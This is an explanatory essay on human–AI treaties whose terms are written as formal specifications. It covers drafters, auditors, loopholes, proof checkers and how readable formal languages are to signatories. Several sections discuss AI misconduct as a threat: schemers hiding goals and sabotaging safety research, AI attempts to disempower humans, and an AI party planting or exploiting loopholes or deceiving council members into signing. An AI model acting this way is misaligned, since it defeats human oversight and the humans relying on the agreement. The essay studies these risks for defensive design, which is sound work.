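# Who writes and who audits the formal specification in a treaty between humans and AI

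## What the formal text of a human–AI treaty does, and what a proof leaves unchecked

A human–AI treaty is a proposed agreement in which people and an advanced AI system each accept limits on what they do, or promise each other something of value. No such treaty exists. Part of one could be a formal specification, which states terms in a logical language that gives every sentence an exact meaning. A computer can then check a proof that a given program meets those terms. The AI would supply the proof, and a small program called a proof checker would accept or reject it.

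A proof that conduct fits the formal text would replace some of the trust that an agreement normally requires. But a proof checker cannot verify that the formal text matches what the human side agreed to. That depends on who wrote the text and who reviewed it before signature.

### Why people discuss agreements with AI systems

Most work on AI safety tries either to give AI systems the goals people want or to control systems whose goals are in doubt. Agreements are for the case where neither has fully worked: an AI system has goals of its own, and a conflict over them would cost both sides a great deal. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model that case as a game in which each party either attacks the other, meaning that it tries to disempower it for good, or leaves it alone. The human payoff comes first in each cell:

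| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Only the order of these figures matters.

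Salib and Goldstein reject an agreement not to attack because nobody could enforce it. After a successful attack, there would be no working court to sue in and perhaps nobody left to sue. They propose instead that the law let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and bring claims for damage. In their model, each small trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 a surprise attack would bring. The argument assumes that people will continue to have something AI systems want to buy. In the final version of the game, mutual attack is still stable, because a party that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Each side therefore needs a reason, in advance, to expect the other to keep the peace.

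*Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) considers a smaller bargain with a weaker partner. A schemer is an AI system that hides its real goals and acts strategically to further them, for instance by sabotaging safety research. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control of the future, and stronger systems that may not share its goals will soon replace it, so it could do better by making a deal with people. In the central example, the developer donates money to a foundation that represents the system's interests. In return, the system demonstrates its misalignment, stops its sabotage and reports the security holes it knows about. Most of the money stays in escrow until people have better tools for judging whether the system kept its side of the deal.

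The obstacles they list come from James Fearon's theory of why rational states go to war. Each side has private information about its abilities and intentions, and can gain by misrepresenting it. Each side also has trouble binding itself to its promises. Of these obstacles, they consider the credibility of human promises the main one, but the AI system's promises have the same weakness wherever people cannot verify them.

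Human promises to an AI system are weak partly because the system is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests using human intermediaries. The lab would sign enforceable contracts with people the AI system trusts, and those people would promise, without legal force, to spend the payment as the system asks. A commenter, Mikhail Samin, objected that the system could hardly tell a real contract from one the lab had faked. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no solution to offer.

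Evidence that present systems respond to such offers is thin. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection directly to Fish.

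Sekatskaya (2026) makes a philosophical case for agreements in *Against Coercion*. Threats of retraining or deletion, Sekatskaya argues, control AI systems only if designers permanently keep an advantage in knowledge and force. Sekatskaya expects designers to lose that advantage and argues that a contract benefiting both sides would be more stable. Others think such agreements are dangerous. Stephen Fowler, replying to Nardo, put very low odds on people bargaining successfully with systems that excel at manipulation. This objection is strongest when the AI is the more capable party, and it is a reason to want terms that let people check compliance without having to be persuaded of anything.

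### Why a formal text is attractive

A treaty between states depends on inspection, reputation, the threat of retaliation, and the negotiators' rough sense of what the other side wants. Much of this weakens when the other side is an AI system more capable than the negotiators. The AI can claim any intention without giving anything up, and its developers cannot reliably determine its real intentions by examining its internal workings. Threatening retaliation is also less effective because the AI might win the conflict.

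A proof does not require trust in whoever produced it. Finding one may take more skill than any human has, but checking it only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a short list of rules. A fairly small program can do that, which is why mathematicians can accept machine-checked proofs of famous theorems from AI systems. In a treaty, the stronger party would find the proofs and the weaker party would keep the program that checks them.

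Take an invented term, the computing clause:

> The AI party may use at most 1,000 units of computing a day unless every member of a human council has consented.

In logic it fits on one line:

> ∀d. use(d) ≤ 1000 ∨ (∀m ∈ Council. consented(m, d))

The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∨ means "or". For every day d, either use on day d is at most 1,000, or every member m of the council consented for day d.

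The AI party could meet this clause by sending all its requests for computing through a small metering program. The program grants a request only if the day's total would stay at or below 1,000, or if every member's consent for that day is already on permanent record. The proof is by induction on the requests. At the start of the day the total is zero, so the clause holds. If it holds after some number of requests, it also holds after the next one. A refused request changes nothing, and a granted one means that either the new total is at most 1,000 or all the consents are on record. The clause therefore holds throughout every day, however many requests the AI party makes and whatever its reasons for making them.

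### From intention to verdict

Five things stand between what the human side wants and the checker's answer, and different parties are responsible for them.

1. **The intended meaning.** This is the set of actions and outcomes the parties mean to allow. No document contains it. People reveal it through what they say and through what they decide when somebody puts a case to them.
2. **The prose text.** The negotiators write down the terms in ordinary language, as in the first version of the computing clause.
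3. **The formal text.** The *drafter* turns the prose into logic. The drafter may be a person, the AI party itself or some other AI system. The *auditor* then confirms that the logic means what the human side agreed to, or sends it back.
4. **The proof.** The *prover*, here the AI party, constructs a proof that its program satisfies the formal text.
5. **The verdict.** The proof checker takes the formal text, an exact description of the program and the proof, and returns "accept" or "reject".

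The checker's inputs are the formal text, the program's description and the proof, not the prose or anything the negotiators said to each other. The names in the formula don't affect the check, so replacing *use* with *rainfall* throughout all three inputs would not change the verdict. Only the auditor compares the logic with the agreement. If the auditor misses a mistake, the proof and the verdict will not reveal it, because both take the formal text as given.

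The computer scientist Alan Perlis described the difficulty: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A drafter can translate the prose into logic very carefully, and an AI system can do it in seconds (with errors of its own), but somebody still has to judge whether the translation is right. The treaty also has to specify which text prevails if the prose and the logic differ.

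### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Sorting is the usual classroom example. A customer wants a program that puts a list of numbers in order, and the drafter specifies that *the output is in increasing order*. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The prover can prove this in a line or two, and the checker correctly accepts the proof, but when the customer enters 3, 1, 2, the program returns an empty list.

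The drafter left out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives both halves of the requirement for a sorting function f, in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. In ordinary notation, with ∧ for "and", it comes to:

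> ∀l. permutation(f(l), l) ∧ IsSorted(f(l))

The empty-list program fails the first half as soon as the input contains a number.

That gap is easy to spot once someone looks for it, but experts have missed a similar one in a specification hardly longer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list also satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. Automated testing exposed the fault, and changing one "if … then" to "if and only if" fixed it.

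Sets make the relation between text and intention exact. Let *I* be the set of courses of action the parties intend to allow, *F* the set the formal text allows, and *P* the set the AI party's program can actually produce. An accepted proof establishes

> P ⊆ F

which means that everything the program can do lies within what the formal text allows. The human side wants P ⊆ I. It can infer this from the proof if F ⊆ I, and the proof contains no information about that. The possible relations between *F* and *I* have names:

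- The formal text is **faithful** if F = I.
- It is **too loose** if *F* contains something outside *I*. Any such action is a **loophole**.
- It is **too strict** if *I* contains something outside *F*.

"The output is in increasing order" is too loose. If the drafter adds that the output must be a permutation of the input, but also requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before, the text becomes too strict, because no output is allowed for the list 2, 2, 5. A text that requires only a strictly increasing output is both too loose and too strict, since it allows the useless empty list and forbids the correct answer 2, 2, 5.

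A term that is too strict will probably be found sooner than one that is too loose, because the party bound by the strict term runs into it and complains. The party bound by a loose term gains from the fault and has no reason to mention it.

Computer scientists have older words for these properties, but they use them inconsistently. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a text "sound" if F ⊆ I and "complete" if I ⊆ F, while Lahiri uses the two words the other way round. There is little dispute about the substance. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, successful verification shows that a program stays within what the specification allows, but not how much else the specification allows.

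Dai and colleagues say that nobody can automate a direct comparison of *F* with *I*, because only the user knows *I*. Lahiri likewise treats the user as the only final authority on whether a specification is correct, though tests can give partial evidence. Both have in mind something like one programmer asking for one function. In a treaty, the intention belongs to many people. They may have agreed on a sentence while meaning different things by it, and they will not have thought about most of the cases it must cover.

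### Trust in the kernel and trust in the context

Anyone who relies on an "accept" is trusting two things, which recent writing on deals with AI systems calls the kernel and the context. The kernel is the checking mechanism, which in a treaty of this kind is the core of the proof checker. The context is everything else that must be true before people can conclude from its verdict that the other side is keeping the agreement.

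Kernels sometimes have bugs. Tristan Stérin used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for bugs and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false theorem. Developers fixed the bugs Stérin reported. The search found no such error in the official kernel of Lean, the programming language and proof assistant used for most recent AI-written proofs. Lean's design also lets people run a finished proof through several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

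In the newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne lists a faulty prover as one way verified code can still go wrong, but considers it far rarer than the others. That is reassuring for ordinary software, where hardly anybody profits from a false proof, but less so for a treaty. A capable party that wanted to cheat would look for such a bug, so the human side would have good reason to use more than one checker.

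Adding more checkers does not verify the context in which the code runs. In 2022 the cryptocurrency UST, designed to hold its price at one dollar, collapsed together with its companion currency LUNA, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared within a week. Neither had a bug, but the price depended on public confidence in the scheme, which a proof that the code ran correctly would not have supplied.

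For the computing clause, the context includes the assumptions that the formal text is faithful, that the metering program in the proof is the one running in the data centre, that its readings match what the processors do, and that no route to the processors bypasses it. People can test a kernel until they are nearly certain of it, but they will rarely be as sure of the context, which they have to judge from what they know about the hardware, the institutions and each other.

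### When humans make the promise

A treaty can place obligations on both sides. If the human side promises to supply a certain amount of computing every day, or to lift a restriction once the AI party has met certain conditions, the AI party needs to audit the formal text, because a loophole in that promise would favour the humans.

A formal text could help with the weakness that Redwood Research identified in human promises. The people who promise to lift a restriction may leave their posts within a few years, and their successors may feel no duty to honour an informal promise. A program could set out the exact conditions for lifting each restriction and raise a public alarm if the conditions are met but the restriction stays in place. The AI party could read the program line by line before agreeing to the treaty. The alarm would not force anyone to act, but it would make a breach harder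 to hide.

AI systems and people will find different parts of the audit difficult. An AI system more capable than its human counterparts will probably read logic better than they do, but it will have trouble checking the context because its developers control much of the information it receives. Transformer points out that researchers often put models into simulated situations without telling them, which gives a model reason to doubt any offer, including a real one. People can inspect the meter in the data centre, but they may be unable to follow the text that specifies what the meter has to show.

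Even a promise written in code depends on people leaving the code alone. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million. Ethereum's community responded by changing the blockchain so that investors got their money back. An AI party with assets in such a program would have to account for people's power to make similar changes. Nardo came to think that a deal's credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from any legal or cryptographic mechanism.

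## Deciding what humans can write without AI help

People could keep the AI party from shaping the formal text by writing all of it themselves. The best evidence that this can work comes from mathematics, where people write the statements first and AI systems now write proofs of them that are too long for anyone to read.

### A two-line statement and a 17-million-line proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than a person could digest. Alpöge himself had not mastered all the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's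 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even so, a day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathlib is a collection of definitions and theorems. It already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a statement without a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording. The statement takes two lines, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation, with → for "if … then", it comes to:

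> ∀s ∈ ℂ. (ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ∧ s ≠ 1) → Re(s) = 1/2

For every complex number s, if the zeta function ζ is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

These two lines determine what the 17 million lines prove. Claude could define any notion it liked in the proof, but its definitions can't change what the statement means, because the statement uses only terms that Mathlib defines. Community members made sure of this by putting the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one called Comparator, then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Even if Claude had defined some intermediate notion strangely, the proof checker would still have required valid steps from it to Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.

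Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case, except that the mathematics was already known. Anthropic had Claude turn a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into Lean. Claude took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, with only occasional instructions from a human researcher. Again a tool checked that the final theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

A treaty could divide the work in the same way. The AI party could invent whatever concepts it needed to prove that its metering program obeys the computing clause, as long as none of them appeared in the clause. The human auditors would then not need to read the proof.

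### The library under the statement

Two lines are enough only because other people have already defined the words in them. In Sutherland's files, the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements depend on 51,692 declarations (named definitions and theorems), about 3.5% as many as the 1,468,418 in the complete proof. That is still far more than a treaty delegation would read, but the delegation could reasonably trust them because mathematicians have used most of these definitions in many other theorems, where a wrong one would probably have caused problems.

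Even with this library, the people who wrote the statement overlooked the case s = 1 in their first version, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. By luck, that value was not zero; if it had been, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit mistakes like this.

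Outside the areas that Mathlib covers well, a short statement may depend on a lot of unchecked text. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of the definitions behind the theorem's statement come from an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

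Xena argues that the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. Mathematicians already knew the classification was true, and a mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable. A treaty has no such safeguard, because a mistake that loosens a clause makes compliance easier to prove.

A treaty would also start without a library of formal definitions. Mathlib defines complex numbers, but no comparable collection defines councils, data centres or consent. Building one in a hurry is risky. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization of mathematics but warn that rushing it and doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

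Writing statements early has a benefit, however, because nobody can adjust them to suit a proof that does not yet exist. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's open collection of unsolved problems in Lean. When researchers announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, they could check it against a statement already in the collection. But people have not written enough such statements to meet demand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test built on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has 68 conjectures. Its creators took 50 from the DeepMind collection and used an AI pipeline to formalize the other 18.

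### What specifications for verified software cost

Programmers have written formal specifications by hand for decades, and in the seL4 project the specification was a small part of the work. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its abstract specification, which describes what the kernel should do, took about 4,900 lines and four person-months. The whole verification, including building the tools, took about 20 person-years, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long.

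CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into instructions for a processor. Its main theorem, that the translated program behaves as the original does, is easy to put into words. But to make "behaves" exact, Xavier Leroy had to define the meaning of C, of the processor's instructions and of several languages in between. In Leroy's 2009 account, these definitions made up about 10% of 42,000 lines, and proofs about three quarters. The project took roughly three person-years.

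AI systems can now take over the proof, which is the laborious part, so people can spend their time on the specification. They would need that time. The seL4 team made about 300 changes to its abstract specification while proving that the kernel's design matched it. Some changes were for convenience, but many came from real mistakes in the design. The proof exposed those mistakes because the people doing it also wanted the specification to be right, and the AI party to a treaty might not want that.

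### How often people get statements wrong

Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false:

> ∀a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ. n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the real theorem is only about positive numbers. Anyone who knows both Lean and the mathematics would notice the error. The computer accepts the statement because it is well-formed, even though it is false.

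The one-line computing clause has a similar fault. If the council has no members, "every member has consented" is true in logic, since no member has failed to consent. The AI party could then use as much computing as it liked. People can fix this by requiring a minimum number of members, but only if they think of the empty council.

Benchmarks give some idea of how common such mistakes are. miniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems, each written in both prose and formal language, which researchers use to test AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found mismatches between the prose and the formal version in more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Many others were easier than the original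 because the formal version left out a condition, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the prose included negative ones. Some of these changes were probably deliberate conveniences, but the formal statement still didn't match the problem.

*Formal Conjectures* describes a more careful process. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, and outside experts audited the first release. By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 incorrect statements in a collection of 7,559, or about one for every 26 entries. This count covers only the mistakes that somebody found, and it may include AI errors as well as human ones, because people wrote the early entries by hand but have used AI tools for most of the recent ones.

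The paper sorts mistakes by where they began. In a translation error, the prose is accurate and explicit, but the formal text departs from it. In an underspecified problem, the prose is accurate but leaves out something that readers normally supply. In a source error, the prose itself is not what its author intended. Erdős Problem 978 was underspecified, and mathematicians added several conditions to the original question after repeated attempts to formalize it. Treaty negotiators could expect to find similar gaps, and they would do better to find them before signing.

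*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists other Erdős problems in the same collection whose meaning changed in translation. Problem 507 is about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, but the formal version let the same point serve as more than one corner. Such a triangle has no area, so the smallest area was always zero. For Problems 566 and 567, Erdős had asked about the ordinary Ramsey number, which counts the points in a network, but the formal version used the size Ramsey number, which counts the connections.

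A mistake of this kind can let an AI system solve an easier problem than the one people meant, but it doesn't always. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 included an extra assumption that nobody had intended. The AI system Aristotle proved the statement without using that assumption, so this particular mistake didn't make the problem easier, but someone had to read the proof to find that out.

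Most known faults in verified software lie outside the part that somebody specified. Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

A case from 2026 follows the same pattern, though AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, a file compression program, guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. For the test in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Claude ran the program over 105 million times on varied and damaged input and found no memory faults in the verified code. But a 156-byte archive that listed its contents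 as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. No theorems covered the part that reads archive headers. Claude also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every running Lean program relies on.

### What a treaty needs beyond mathematics

Experts can agree on exact definitions of compression, sorting and prime numbers, but not of "harm", "consent" or "control". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring that an AI system never cause harm to a person. To write that requirement, somebody has to define both harm and causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of each, but neither is easy to define in general. A narrower definition for one setting is sometimes possible.

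Their proposal divides a safety guarantee into three parts: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that checks the system against both. A specification that mentions people or machines usually has no meaning without a world model. The computing clause needs one too, although it looks like arithmetic:

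| Words in the clause | What people can write exactly | What depends on the world |
|---|---|---|
| "at most 1,000 … a day" | A sum, a limit, and a day that starts at midnight UTC | Whether the clock is right |
| "units of computing" | A number of arithmetic operations at a given precision | Whether the meter's count matches what the processors did |
| "the AI party" | A register of programs | Whether unregistered copies or successors exist, and who acts for them |
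| "use" | The total of all requests granted by the meter | Whether any computing bypasses the meter |
| "every member of a human council" | A list of names with a minimum length | Whether the people on the list are alive and still hold office |
| "has consented" | A valid digital signature, dated before the use | Whether the signer understood the request and was free to refuse |

A small human team could write the middle column in an afternoon and check it in a few days. Most of the clause's value lies in the right-hand column. A signature is easy to define, but the negotiators wanted the council's consent so that people would keep a real choice. An AI party could satisfy the middle column completely by deceiving seven people into signing.

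Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of assuming too many effects. The clause could therefore count all the computing in a building as the AI party's unless the meter shows otherwise. People can write such a rule without understanding every route around the meter. But the rule makes the clause too strict, and the AI party would probably object.

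The 2024 paper also sorts ways of obtaining a specification into levels, from specifications that people write by hand to ones that an AI system synthesises and people audit. When it was published, AI systems could not yet write proofs millions of lines long. Since then, producing a proof has become much easier, but auditing a specification has not. Having people audit specifications instead of writing them saves less effort than it may seem to, because a person who audits a definition of consent must still work out what consent should mean. Because a single adequate specification is hard to write, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several at once, or a range of them weighted by probability.

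A drafting team would have little support. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) surveyed the tools people use to turn their intentions into rules a machine can check. It found no shared vocabulary, no agreed principles of good design, no standard way to combine specifications from different teams, and few settled practices for changing them. People who know a subject usually can't write formal specifications about it, so they depend on a specialist to translate. The paper makes an exception for some narrow areas. Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, has exact semantics and an orderly way to manage new versions. A drafting team could borrow from Cedar for the council's signatures, but would find nothing as mature for "free to refuse".

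Rules in plain language have the opposite weakness. Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, lets people without technical training write the rules. But the same word can mean different things in two sets of principles, so nobody can combine them reliably.

### Are human mistakes safer than an AI's?

A common argument for human authorship is that a clumsy text written by people is safer than a polished one written by an AI. On this view, people make mistakes at random, whereas an AI drafter with its own interests might place its mistakes where they help it most.

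The benchmark evidence only partly supports the first half of this claim. Human mistakes cluster in predictable places: zero, the empty set, two points that coincide, and inputs for which a function has no proper value. A capable prover would look there first. The mistakes may also tend to make statements easier to prove than the originals, as many did in miniF2F, and in a treaty an easier statement would mean a looser obligation.

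Even mistakes that really were random would not stay harmless, because the AI party can search the whole text and use whichever mistake suits it. Suppose a treaty has 50 clauses and each has a 2% chance of containing a loophole, independently of the others. The chance that the treaty contains at least one is

> 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. The 2% is only for illustration, but it is about half the rate at which contributors to *Formal Conjectures* found and fixed errors. A party that needs one loophole cares little whether the other 49 clauses are sound.

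To be dangerous, a loophole must be valuable to the AI party and hard for reviewers to see. An accidental loophole has both qualities only by chance, whereas a drafter that plants one can choose it for both and spread it over several clauses that look innocent separately. Human authorship therefore still probably limits the harm from the worst loophole more than it reduces the number of loopholes, but only if the human authors work without the AI party's help. If they ask it which definition of "use" is standard, they may copy its preferences into the text without realizing it.

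### How much to write

A human team could write all the clauses, definitions and the world model itself, which is realistic for a treaty with a few narrow terms. The seL4 specification took a few months to write, and a metering program is much simpler than an operating-system kernel. But the team would need people who can write logic, and the task grows quickly once the text has to describe hardware, organisations and ways of deceiving people. A tired team that writes thousands of lines may produce a worse text than a team that writes fifty and has time to argue about them.

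The human team could instead write only the top-level statements and the definitions they use, and leave the AI party to supply everything else the proof needs. This is the best-tested choice, because the Riemann and Fermat proofs both worked this way. It requires a strict rule that no term in a top-level statement may depend on a definition the AI party wrote. If the team relaxes that rule to save effort, it will be in the same position as the mathematicians with 5,600 lines of group definitions that perhaps nobody has checked, except that they have independent reasons to believe their result and the team does not.

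The least demanding choice is for people to write only test cases and vetoes. An AI system drafts the text, and people decide what it should allow in particular situations and reject drafts that get those situations wrong. Any council member could write a case such as "Six of seven members have signed and the seventh is ill: refuse", because it takes no formal logic. *Formal Conjectures* uses tests alongside its definitions, and tests and other supporting statements make up more than a third of the collection. But a finite list of cases doesn't settle what the text allows in other situations, so a drafter that has seen the list can satisfy every case and still leave a loophole.

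A single clause can mix these choices. People can write the limit, the day, the register and the signature rule themselves, because they can define those exactly. They may have no definition they trust for whether a member was free to refuse, only judgements about cases, such as that a member who signed after a threat did not consent and one who signed after a long argument probably did.

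## Choosing a formal language that human signatories can read

Even if specialists write every clause, the people who sign the treaty have to know what the clauses allow. Most of them will not be logicians. They could rely on a specialist's summary, but the proof checker will apply only the formal text. The language therefore has to be exact enough for proofs and plain enough for a signatory to predict how a clause applies to a particular case.

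### Six candidate languages

Catala is a programming language for law. In a Catala file, the code for each article stands beside the article's text, so a lawyer can compare them piece by piece. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) built the language around general rules and exceptions, which is how many statutes are structured. The program uses the general rule unless an exception applies. For the computing clause, the general rule would set the day's limit at 1,000 units, and an exception would lift it once every council member had consented. The designers gave up a more general way of ranking exceptions, partly because they found it nearly impossible to explain. They don't expect lawyers to write Catala alone, so a lawyer and a programmer work on the code together.

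Controlled English looks like ordinary English but has fixed rules of meaning. Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, translates each sentence into logic. In everyday English, "every member approves a request" could mean that all the members approve the same request or that each may approve a different one. Attempto uses the second reading because "every" comes before "a" in the sentence. Logical English, developed by Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London, turns sentences of the form "… if … and …" into a program. Such programs usually treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it. "No member has objected" would count as true if the record contained no objection, even if nobody had asked the members.

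In FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements, users fill in a sentence template with the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. FRET then converts the sentence into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "in the next step" and U for "until". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a similar tool, LTLMoP, which accepts robot goals in structured English.

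| Language | What a signatory sees | What it expresses well | Main difficulty for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catala | Articles of law beside their code | Calculations with rules and exceptions | Computes one case at a time, with no statement about all possible cases |
| Logical English | Sentences with "if" and "and" | Rules and exceptions | Silence in the record can count as "no" |
| Attempto | Ordinary-looking sentences | "Every", "some", "not" and "if" | Readers may not know the fixed rules of meaning |
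| FRET | Sentences with fixed slots | When a component must respond | Says little about people and institutions |
| Temporal logic | Short formulas | Order and timing over an unlimited period | Readers misjudge "always" and "until" |
| Lean | Mathematical notation and code | Almost any mathematical statement, with its proof | Takes long training to read |

A treaty could show signatories a text in Catala or controlled English and use Lean underneath, but someone would have to show that the two agree. The Catala team did something similar for the most delicate step in their compiler. The translation code was only about 100 lines, but the proof took 3,500 lines and a month of work. The proof also showed that the usual form of the correctness theorem did not hold for their design.

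### What Catala uncovered in French law

The team first tried Catala on the 27 articles of the Social Security Code that govern French family benefits. The resulting program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. When the team compared it with OpenFisca, the software behind the state's online calculator, they found that OpenFisca applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The mistake has since been corrected.

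Housing benefits, which about 5.5 million people receive, were a bigger project. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare the state's software with the law. One version of the software was unreadable and the other was unpublished, so they wrote their own program, which covered 106 pages of law in 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing it together, in addition to 120 hours of legal research and other programming.

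This time they found mistakes in the law. One ministerial order gave €459 where it should have given €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022. Negotiators can therefore find errors in their prose by writing a formal text, provided that a lawyer is present to say what the prose should have been.

The researchers also found choices that programmers had made without anyone noticing. For example, a benefits form asks for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because having that date makes the calculation easier. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the same project, groups such choices into three types: imprecision, simplification and making cases invisible.

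Interviews at the ministries showed how the party that controls the code can influence the rules. If the agency that pays the benefits says it cannot program a regulation, the ministry rewrites the regulation. The ministries cannot see the agency's code and lack the expertise to inspect it. The agency also chooses the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. A human side that couldn't read its own treaty would depend on the AI party in much the same way.

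France's public finance administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But most government projects that turn law into code are still pilots, and they concentrate on rules such as eligibility and tax calculations. Catala's introductory book urges caution about automating anything beyond tax and social benefits. A computing limit is similar to the rules in those areas, unlike a promise not to deceive the council.

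### How well people understand formal text

In a small trial, Catala's designers showed part of the US tax code and its Catala version to 18 law students who had never programmed. The code contained a planted bug, a ≥ where there should have been a ≤. After a short introduction and 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Only two of those seven had spotted the bug. The designers found this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but it is worrying for a treaty, where a reversed inequality would turn a maximum into a minimum.

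*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles measured quantities and time intervals. They decided whether every plan that met the specification would win for the blue team. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" or "invalid because it allows a loss". Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

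On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right, a mistake that would let a loophole through in a treaty.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Each specification had only 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable to humans. None of the papers tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

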